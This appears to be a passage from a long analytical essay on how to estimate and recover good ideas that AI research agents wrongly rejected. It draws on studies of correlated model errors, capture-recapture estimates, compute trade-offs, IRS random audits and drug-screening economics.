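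Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs, and then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have been turned down by 20 out of 20 firms. In the simulation, about 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so 20% isn't an error rate, but it suggests that getting a second model's opinion, or even a twentieth, might do little for a rejected idea.

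*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which is worrying for anyone who expects better models to make better checkers. Nine models also graded other models' answers, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accuracy was taken into account. A checker similar to the agent that rejected an idea would probably also find the agent's reasons more convincing than it should.

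*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better, and agreed with the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The three judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for near copies of an idea.

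Mistakes in the reference answers may account for part of that correlation. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, three models that otherwise erred independently would appear to have errors correlated at about 0.4, because all three would usually answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause. They found almost the same correlation after adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models, but that adjustment may not remove the effect of wrong reference answers.

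These studies are about answering questions, and nobody appears to have measured how often two research agents fail on the same good idea. Shared errors matter a great deal if the second agent only reads the idea and gives an opinion, but they may matter less if each agent has to run an experiment, since the result can correct a mistaken expectation.

A recheck can be much less informative if the second model shares the first model's weaknesses. Suppose that 5% of a group of rejected ideas would work, and that the second model never wrongly reports success. If it recognises 70% of the good ideas, an idea on which it fails still has a 1.6% chance of being good. If it recognises only 20% of them because of the shared weaknesses, that chance is 4%, barely below the original 5%.

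Using a model from a different company isn't enough to make the recheck independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average between the leading models and five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) was only 0.07. Adding the small models to a group of six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But small models may be unable to carry out a difficult research idea, so a programme might use them to suggest which rejected ideas to recheck in addition to the random sample.

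It is also a mistake to let several models vote on whether an idea is promising. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Finding the correct dissenter in a legal quiz requires the answer key, but in research an experiment can often show which model is right. If one checker gets an idea to work and the others don't, the programme should try to replicate that result instead of rejecting the idea by majority vote.

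Some mistakes are common to all the models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on the same questions, about 3% of the total, in each of two sets. In one set, this was 30 times as many shared failures as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, and in the other it was six times as many. The counts were small, at 16 and 6 questions, but a low average correlation still doesn't rule out a group of ideas that every available model would reject.

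Using a different method of checking may reveal errors that using a different model would not. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks an argument step by step with two that judge it as a whole. At least one of the three methods was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two of these. To recheck a rejected idea, a second team could use another dataset or a different kind of experiment, as long as it tests the same claim.

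### What a human team adds

People seem to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those figures compare models with models and people with people, but a recheck depends on how often people make the same mistakes as the agent. Language models learn from what people write, so if most researchers in a field dismiss a technique, the agent and the human team may both dismiss it.

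Human opinions of untested ideas are also a weak standard. Bao, Wu and colleagues (*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 2026) asked researchers with recent preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and 6,749 responded. They were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and gave more weight to whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than to whether it was new. Bao and colleagues also found that, in reviews from 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People who judge rejected ideas without testing them will therefore introduce their own preferences.

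Having people carry out the ideas is better but slow. In the study by Si and colleagues, each idea took about 100 hours. At that pace, 300 rechecks would take one person about 15 years of full-time work, and 20 would take about one year. A programme could give a small random subset of the sampled ideas to people and the rest to agents, then see whether people succeed where agents failed. A fair comparison would need similar amounts of computing and working time, because a human team with 100 hours per idea differs from an agent with two hours in budget as well as judgement.

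### Hiding which ideas the agent rejected

A checker who knows that an agent rejected every idea on the list has good reason to expect failure. Suppose that 0.5% of the ideas are good, and that an early experiment gives a hopeful result that good ideas produce ten times as often as bad ones. The idea still has only about a 5% chance of being good, so a sensible checker might well stop there. If 10% of the ideas were good, the same result would put the chance at 53%, and the checker would probably carry on.

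A programme can reach that 10% by mixing 32 ideas known to work with 300 rejected ones. Some of the 32 could be planted ideas, which also measure sensitivity, and others could be successes that the agent pursued. The programme should also add some pursued ideas that failed, so checkers can't assume every pursued idea works. It should write all the descriptions in the same style and leave out the scores, the reasons for rejection and any earlier code. Checkers who expect more successes may report more false successes, which is another reason to replicate every reported success.

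Some evidence suggests that expectations change results. When Ho and colleagues told language models to presume that proposals were unsound, the models rejected many more of the sound ones. Telling a model that another agent has already rejected an idea might have a similar but weaker effect. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the organisers hid the duplication from the committees by giving the copies the ID numbers of withdrawn submissions, but they had to tell the authors, who received two sets of reviews. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with higher scores, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the acceptance rate of the papers in the experiment. A checker who thinks an idea is hopeless might also put in less effort.

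Lawyers have a related worry about their elusion tests, in which reviewers know that somebody has already judged every document irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists this knowledge as one possible source of bias, but doesn't measure its effect. It recommends sampling documents that reviewers marked relevant, documents they marked irrelevant, and documents nobody read.

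That wider sample also finds mistakes that an elusion test can't. ACEDS gives an invented example of a collection of five million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and software has discarded the other four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so the search seems to have found 76% of all the relevant documents. But further samples show that 25,000 of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant, which puts the true figure at 37%.

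A study by the law firm Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, found a similar gap in a real case. The elusion test put the share of relevant documents found at 100%, but an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the search had classified each document, put it at 64%. Redgrave attributes the difference to documents that the first reviewers had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant. Those documents were never in the discarded pile, which is all an elusion test samples, so hiding the classifications from the expert does not explain the difference.

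For a research programme, these correspond to pursued ideas that the agent tested and wrongly judged to have failed. Adding pursued ideas to the rechecks can therefore reveal these errors as well as disguise the rejected ideas. In the first section's invented programme, suppose that 5 of the 80 pursued ideas recorded as failures would have succeeded in a proper test. The programme would then have lost 23 of 43 good ideas (53%) instead of 18 of 38 (47%).

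### Estimating what both teams missed

If two teams recheck the same ideas independently, the overlap between their successes gives an estimate of how many misses both overlooked. Suppose one team finds 10 misses and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to recognise about 40% of misses. Its 8 finds would then be 40% of the total, which gives

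total misses = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The teams together found 14 of the estimated 20 misses in the sample, so about 6 remain. If the sample was a tenth of the reject pile, the estimate for the whole pile is 200. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in the next.

Even if the teams work independently, this estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 5. Shared blind spots would also make the estimate too low. If the sample contained another 20 misses that neither team could recognise, the true number would be 40. One team would still find 10 misses and the other 8, with 4 in common, so they would still estimate 20 and could not detect the error from their results. Across all 40 misses, the correlation between the two teams' results would be 0.29, about half of what Hossain and colleagues measured between the errors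 of leading models.

False successes raise the estimate instead, because two teams rarely make the same one by chance. If two of the first team's finds and two of the second's were false, and none of these were among the four in common, removing them would lower the estimate to 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The programme should therefore confirm every find before using the formula.

The method also needs a sample with many misses. At a false omission rate of 0.5%, each team would have to recheck 4,000 ideas for the sample to contain 20 misses. A sample of 300 would contain one or two, and if the teams found none of the same misses, the formula would divide by zero. A small programme could combine several rounds, but it should report the result as a minimum if both teams use similar models.

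### Ideas that people can't judge

An agent may propose ideas that no available person understands well enough to assess. For some of these, a test can replace human judgement. If a new training method is supposed to make a model more accurate, a team can try it on fresh data and compare the scores without knowing why it works. If an idea leads to a mathematical theorem, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) can confirm the proof even if no mathematician can follow it. Ding and colleagues rank ways of checking an AI agent's claims, with formal proof at the top, tests that run code or physical experiments below it, and another model's opinion near the bottom.

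A formal proof establishes only the statement written in formal language, which may differ from what its writer meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) used language models to turn descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications, then compared the specifications in pairs. When both in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way about 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Writing the two in different formal languages reduced these rates to 22% and 6%. Two matching specifications can therefore both misstate the task, so a person still has to check that the theorem matches the idea's original claim.

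Experiments also depend on someone interpreting the measurements correctly. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later critics questioned whether it had identified the materials correctly. The robots had made something each time, but whether they had succeeded depended on the analysis.

Confirming that an idea works is much easier than confirming that it doesn't. If the checker finds a proof, a proof assistant can verify it, but if the checker finds none, the theorem may still be true. Similarly, a failed experiment may mean only that the checker wasn't capable enough to make the idea work. A checker about as capable as the agent that rejected the idea will often fail for the same reasons, so the estimated number of wrong rejections will be too low even if every reported success is genuine.

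Checkers of informal arguments are more likely both to accept wrong arguments and to reject correct ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could detect most of the errors in written proofs, but prompts designed to find errors also made them reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Such a checker would be useful for reviewing accepted results, but in a recheck of rejected ideas it would wrongly reject some correct ones.

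Other ideas have no decisive test, so rechecking them ends in an opinion. An experiment can show that a safety method works on current models, but not that it will work on much more capable ones, and no proof can establish that a research question is important. If the checker and the agent learned from similar data, they may well agree whether or not the idea is good, so their agreement is weak evidence. A disagreement is more useful if the checker can point to a specific error in the agent's reasoning, or propose an experiment whose outcome depends on which of them is right. People may be able to confirm the error or run the experiment even if they couldn't have judged the original idea.

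A programme should count ideas without a decisive test as unresolved, not as correct rejections. Suppose it rechecks 300 ideas, confirms one miss, and has no decisive test for 60 of the others. Counting all 60 as correct rejections would give a false omission rate of 0.3% for the sample, but if all 60 were misses, the rate would be 20%.

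## How much compute should go to rechecks instead of new ideas?

Every recheck uses compute that could have tested a new idea. Rechecks sometimes recover a good idea, and they may also show how to reject ideas more accurately and whether the current rejection process can be trusted. The recovered ideas rarely justify the compute by themselves, so the case for rechecks depends mostly on whether the results will improve someone's decisions.

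### What the new ideas would have produced

DeepScientist used an average of about 18 GPU hours per test, so 300 rechecks would take about 5,400 GPU hours, or 27% of the project's compute. Since 1.9% of the tested ideas were advances, 300 new tests would produce five or six. If 0.5% of the rejected ideas are misses, as in the earlier examples, 300 rechecks would recover one or two.

Let q be the share of compute that goes to rechecks, s the success rate among tested ideas and f the false omission rate. The programme loses a share q of its tests but gets some successes back from the rechecks, so

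share of successes lost = q × (1 − f/s)

With q at 5%, this is 5% × (1 − 0.5/1.9), or about 3.7%.

That figure depends on the 0.5%, which nobody has measured. If the pile contains no misses, the loss is the full 5%. The formula assumes that a recheck uses no more compute than an ordinary test and always gets the right answer. If rechecks use four times as much compute and recognise 80% of the misses, the loss is 4.7%. The formula also assumes that a recovered idea is worth as much as a new one, and that successes rise in proportion to compute.

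The last assumption may be too favourable to rechecks. In a separate one-week experiment by Weng and colleagues, DeepScientist produced one advance with four GPUs and eleven with sixteen. They call the relationship nearly linear, but four times the hardware gave eleven times the advances, perhaps because the parallel searches shared their findings. If advances rose that steeply, 5% less compute would mean about 8.5% fewer advances. With counts this small, the steep rise could easily be luck.

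For a project of DeepScientist's size, 5% of the compute is enough for only about 55 rechecks. Even if the system's scores were no better than chance at picking good ideas, a sample of that size would contain no wrongly rejected ideas about 35% of the time. A project ten times as large could do 300 rechecks with 2.7% of its compute.

### When to loosen the filter

Pursued ideas succeed at 1.9% and rejected ones at an assumed 0.5%, which seems to show that the programme should leave its filter alone. But a looser filter doesn't replace an average pursued idea with an average rejected one. If total compute is fixed, the programme starts testing the best-scoring ideas it now rejects and stops testing the worst-scoring ideas it now pursues. Moving m tests across the threshold changes the number of successes by

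m × (success rate just below the threshold − success rate just above it)

and neither average appears in the formula. If the two groups need different amounts of compute, the programme should compare successes per GPU hour instead.

The two invented programmes below are about the size of DeepScientist. They have the same averages, and both have a false-negative rate of 48%.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
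|---|---|---|
| Success rate, best 300 pursued ideas | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate, other 800 pursued ideas | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Success rate, best 400 rejected ideas | 0.5% | 4% |
| Success rate, other 3,500 rejected ideas | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Average, pursued ideas | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Average, rejected ideas | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Change in successes from moving 400 tests | −1 | +13 |

Programme A rejects nearly half of its good ideas, but it should keep its filter because good ideas are so rare among its rejections that looking for them wastes compute. Programme B should loosen its filter immediately, which would raise its successes from 21 to 34.

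If programme B selected ideas only by a score that ranked them correctly, its best rejected ideas would be no better than the worst ones it pursued. Some specific rule must therefore be keeping good ideas out, such as a ban on a whole family of mechanisms or a scoring rule that undervalues one field. The programme should relax that rule and leave the general threshold where it is.

If the programme would otherwise spend the compute on a fresh batch of ideas, it should compare the rejected ideas with the ones it would pick from that batch, which may succeed at a rate closer to 1.9%. If it has extra compute, it should keep going down the list as long as the expected benefit of the next test is worth more than the compute it uses. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe the same kind of rule for companies deciding which product changes to adopt. The company uses Bayes's rule to combine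 a test result with what it knew beforehand, and adopts the change if its expected quality exceeds the cost of implementing it.

The threshold also implies that compute for rechecks should come from the worst-scoring tests. If programme A replaced 300 average tests with random rechecks, it would lose about four successes, compared with less than one if it replaced 300 of its worst-scoring tests.

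### When an estimate is worth paying for

A programme can estimate the success rate of ideas just above its threshold from its log, but it needs rechecks to estimate the rate just below. Whether those rechecks are worth running depends on the value of information, which is how much better the programme expects to do by deciding after it sees a result instead of before. If no possible result would change the decision, that value is zero.

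Suppose there is a 5% chance that a programme resembles B and a 95% chance that it resembles A. Moving 400 tests without checking would gain 13 successes if it resembles B and lose one if it resembles A. That is an average loss of 0.3 successes, so the programme should keep its filter as it is.

Suppose the programme first rechecks a random 100 of its best 400 rejected ideas instead of running 100 of its worst-scoring tests. It moves the other 300 tests only if at least two rechecks succeed, which happens 94% of the time in B and 6% of the time in A. Averaged over both possibilities, the gain is about 0.2 successes, which hardly justifies the effort. But if the programme generates a similar set of ideas every month and applies the result for another eleven months, the average gain is about six successes. The 100 rechecks use 9% of one month's compute and less than 1% of the year's.

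Most of the value of rechecking therefore comes from reusing the answer. A project in its last month has little reason to check its filter, but a laboratory that will run the same agent for a year has good reason to, even if it thinks a serious fault is unlikely. The calculation assumes that rechecks are always right and that the agent stays the same all year. If the laboratory replaces the agent after two months, the value falls accordingly.

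It therefore makes sense to do many rechecks soon after a change of model or selection rule, then fewer later, while continuing to recheck a small random sample in case the ideas or the agent's behaviour change. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* derives an exact formula for the value of an experiment when the quality of ideas is normally distributed. It also predicts the best sample size when each experiment has a fixed cost plus a cost that rises with its size. Rechecks use compute in much the same way because of their set-up, but with a success rate of 0.5%, the quality of ideas is far from normally distributed.

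Checking whether the filter can be trusted is also valuable when the result could change a decision. If rechecking a random sample would determine whether an agent may drop safety ideas without human review, it may be worth a lot of compute even if it recovers no good ideas. But if the laboratory would let the agent do so regardless of the results, the rechecks provide only reassurance.

### How the US tax agency divides its audits

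Tax authorities make a similar choice every year, because an audit of a randomly chosen taxpayer uses staff who could have audited a likely evader. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, puts the tax that Americans owed but didn't pay on time at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The Internal Revenue Service estimates part of that sum from random audits. It also uses them to build the scoring system that picks targets for its ordinary audits, and this better targeting makes up for some of the staff time that random audits take.

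The IRS has nevertheless cut its random audits, from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to around 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2018, according to GAO. The IRS attributes the reduction since 2016 to declining resources. Of the 4,000 returns for 2021, it drew 1,500 at random from groups designed to reveal new kinds of evasion, with every return having some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax bill substantially.

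The smaller sample has made it harder to produce estimates for particular groups. The random audits used to include over 2,500 people claiming a tax credit for low earners, and now include fewer than 500. The pressure to cut has probably not eased. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports that the IRS lost over a third of its examination and collection staff and started 30% fewer audits of individuals.

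Even a thorough audit misses a lot. The IRS adjusts its estimates of tax evasion to account for what its examiners probably overlooked, and this raised the estimate for sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion. Officials told GAO that they can't easily validate the adjustment, because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. A research programme, however, can recheck the same idea any number of times.

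Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, investigated whether one set of audits could both recover tax and measure evasion. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, with known results, to simulate nine years of choosing which returns to audit. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. A model used 500 pieces of information from each return to predict how much tax an audit would add, and learned from earlier audits after a year's delay.

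Adaptive bin sampling sorts tax returns into bins by predicted adjustment. It is more likely to select bins with higher predictions, and it chooses returns at random within the selected bin. A setting controls how strongly it favours the high bins. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the estimate can be unbiased. Estimates from rejected ideas can also be unbiased when the ideas are drawn at different rates, as long as those rates are known.

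The table compares one version of bin sampling with other methods. Bias and spread (the standard deviation across 20 repetitions) are percentages of the true average adjustment.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
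| The same mixture, estimate from the random audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bin sampling recovered over three times as much tax as random auditing and 7% less than pure targeting, though the 7% difference was within the uncertainty of the comparison. Its estimates varied more than those from a fully random sample, but less than those based on the few random audits in the mixture.

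However, the biased estimates were often closer to the truth. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error was about 10% for the mixture with a model-based estimate and about 25% for bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider the model-based estimate unacceptable for many public purposes, because its bias isn't guaranteed to stay small. The same concern applies to rejected ideas if the model makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that rejected them.

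A research programme would probably have to give up more than this to measure its misses. Almost half of the random audits added at least $200 to a tax bill, so the model had hundreds of informative cases to learn from in 600 audits, whereas 600 rechecks at a false omission rate of 0.5% would find about three misses. Every method also began with two years of random audits, so even the method that chose only the taxpayers with the highest predictions had learned from 1,200 randomly chosen ones.

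### What a missed compound costs

Drug researchers have a more direct way of deciding when to stop checking. After a first screen, they must choose how many of the best-scoring compounds to test again. *An Economic Framework to Prioritize Confirmatory Tests after a High-Throughput Screen* (Swamidass, Bittker and colleagues, 2010) calculates the marginal cost of discovery, which is what researchers must spend to find one more active compound at the current point in the list. It makes sense to keep testing until that cost exceeds what another active compound is worth. Researchers often set a statistical limit instead, such as the share of false hits they will tolerate. The paper argues that the question is economic and that a fixed statistical limit leads to irrational choices.

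The simplest estimate of the compute needed for one more success is the compute per test divided by the test's chance of success. At 18 GPU hours per test, one more success takes 450 GPU hours among the best rejected ideas in programme B and 2,400 among the worst-scoring pursued ideas. In programme A's reject pile, it takes 3,600. A laboratory willing to use up to 3,000 GPU hours for one more success would recheck programme B's best rejected ideas but not programme A's reject pile.

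Swamidass and colleagues tried their method in real experiments as well as simulations, and in at least one screen it found 157 active compounds that had been wrongly labelled inactive. This is good evidence that a fixed limit can end the search too early. The method works down a ranked list and doesn't sample the rest, so the 157 compounds aren't an estimate of how many the screen missed.

Two drug-discovery papers weigh the cost of testing more compounds against the value of the hits found. *Maximizing gain in high-throughput screening using conformal prediction* assigns a gain of 400 units to each hit and a cost of 6, 10 or 14 units to each compound tested. At those costs, testing a group of compounds produces a net gain only if more than 1.5%, 2.5% or 3.5% of them, respectively, are hits. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* describes a robot scientist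 called Eve, which can learn to choose compounds instead of testing all of them. Its developers measured the benefit of choosing as the savings from compounds not tested, minus the cost of missed hits and of the learning cycles.

Eve's developers could count the missed hits because the robot had already tested all 14,400 compounds in the library. A research programme has to estimate its own missed hits from a sample. It also has to decide how much a success is worth, which is harder for a research idea than for a compound that blocks a protein. Swamidass, Calhoun and colleagues (2011) point out in *Utility-Aware Screening with Clique-Oriented Prioritization* that most methods treat all confirmed compounds as equally valuable, and they base their own method on what screeners would prefer to find.

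### Do the missed ideas matter?

One view is that a programme with plenty of ideas can lose some good ones without much harm. DeepScientist proposed more than four ideas for each one it tested, and on the figures above a recheck is about a quarter as likely to succeed as a new test. Speculative Technologies' *Efficiency, Fat Ideas, and False Negatives* (2022) explains that anyone who wants the highest return per dollar should reject ideas quickly and prefer a thousand wrongly rejected ideas to one expensive failure.

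According to the essay, this strategy rejects some ideas too early because they take a lot of work to assess, and a quick assessment can't show their value. The essay calls these fat ideas. Its examples include research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, which eventually led to GLP-1 drugs, and work on yogurt cultures that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They show that fat ideas can be enormously valuable, but not how often, because the examples were chosen for having succeeded. A fair assessment would also count the curiosity-driven studies of animals and bacteria that led nowhere.

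DeepScientist provides a smaller example of one success leading to others. Its first advance in detecting AI text, T-Detect, became the starting point for two better methods within two weeks. If the system had dropped T-Detect, it might have missed all three methods, although it might also have reached the later two another way.

Research on product testing treats rare, very valuable ideas most carefully. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to some randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) consider how a company should divide a limited number of users among its ideas. If most of the gains come from ordinary ideas, it should run a few large tests. If most come from rare, huge successes, it should test many ideas on fewer users each. In an earlier version of the work, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) found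 extremely heavy tails in experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, meaning that much of the gain came from rare, extreme successes.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarises the two extremes. The company should divide its users equally among all its ideas if the tails are sufficiently heavy, and put all its users into a single test if the tails are light and it has few enough users.

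Heavy tails are therefore a reason to reject fewer ideas without testing them, but not a reason to give each rejected idea a long recheck, since a huge effect shows up even in a small test. This applies only partly to research, because of the bugs, set-up work and scale effects described earlier.

Heavy tails alone don't favour rejected ideas over new ones, since a new idea could also be hugely valuable. With success rates of 0.5% for rechecks and 1.9% for new tests, a recheck is as good a use of compute as a new test only if the average wrongly rejected idea is worth about 3.8 times the average successful new one. That could happen if an agent tends to reject unusual ideas and unusual ideas are more often very valuable. Both are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured either for AI research agents.

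### Why the value missed is harder to estimate than the number missed

A random sample could in principle settle the matter by showing how much the missed ideas are worth. The programme would give each miss found a value v, add up the values and divide by p, the share of rejected ideas that it rechecks. The variance of this estimate is approximately

(1 − p)/p × sum of v² over all the misses in the pile

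If every miss is worth 1, the sum is the number of misses, and the formula is the same as the earlier one for counting them. Squaring the values makes little difference when they are similar, but a large difference when one is much larger than the rest.

Suppose 3,900 rejected ideas include 20 misses, of which 19 are worth 1 each and one is worth 100, for a total value of 119. With 300 rechecks, the estimated number of misses has a standard error of about 15, or 77% of the true number. The estimate of their total value has a standard error of about 347, or 290% of the true value. Reducing that to 77% would take about 2,100 rechecks.

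The standard error doesn't show how misleading a single sample can be. No sample of 300 gives an estimate near the true total of 119. About 92% of samples omit the big idea, and their estimates average 19, less than a sixth of the true total. In the other 8%, the big idea alone adds 1,300 to the estimate, eleven times the true total.

The average value of a miss is even harder to estimate if values follow a power law, where the chance that a miss is worth more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 2 or less, the variance of the values is infinite. With α at 1.5, halving the error in the average takes about eight times as many misses, rather than the four times needed when the variance is finite. A programme that finds only one or two misses has too little data to estimate α.

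In the example, the average miss is worth about 6 units, well above the break-even point of 3.8. If each newly found success is worth 1 unit, 300 rechecks recover about 9 units on average, while 300 new tests produce fewer than 6. Rechecks are therefore the better use of compute, but more than nine samples in ten would make new tests look better.

To catch very large misses, a programme could instead give every rejected idea a short test designed to detect only large effects. At one GPU hour each, testing all 3,900 would take less compute than 300 full rechecks. Whether this is feasible depends on the set-up and how many bugs the coding agent introduces. Failed trials in DeepScientist often crashed. If 60% of the short tests also crashed, the search would have less than a 50% chance of finding the most important idea.
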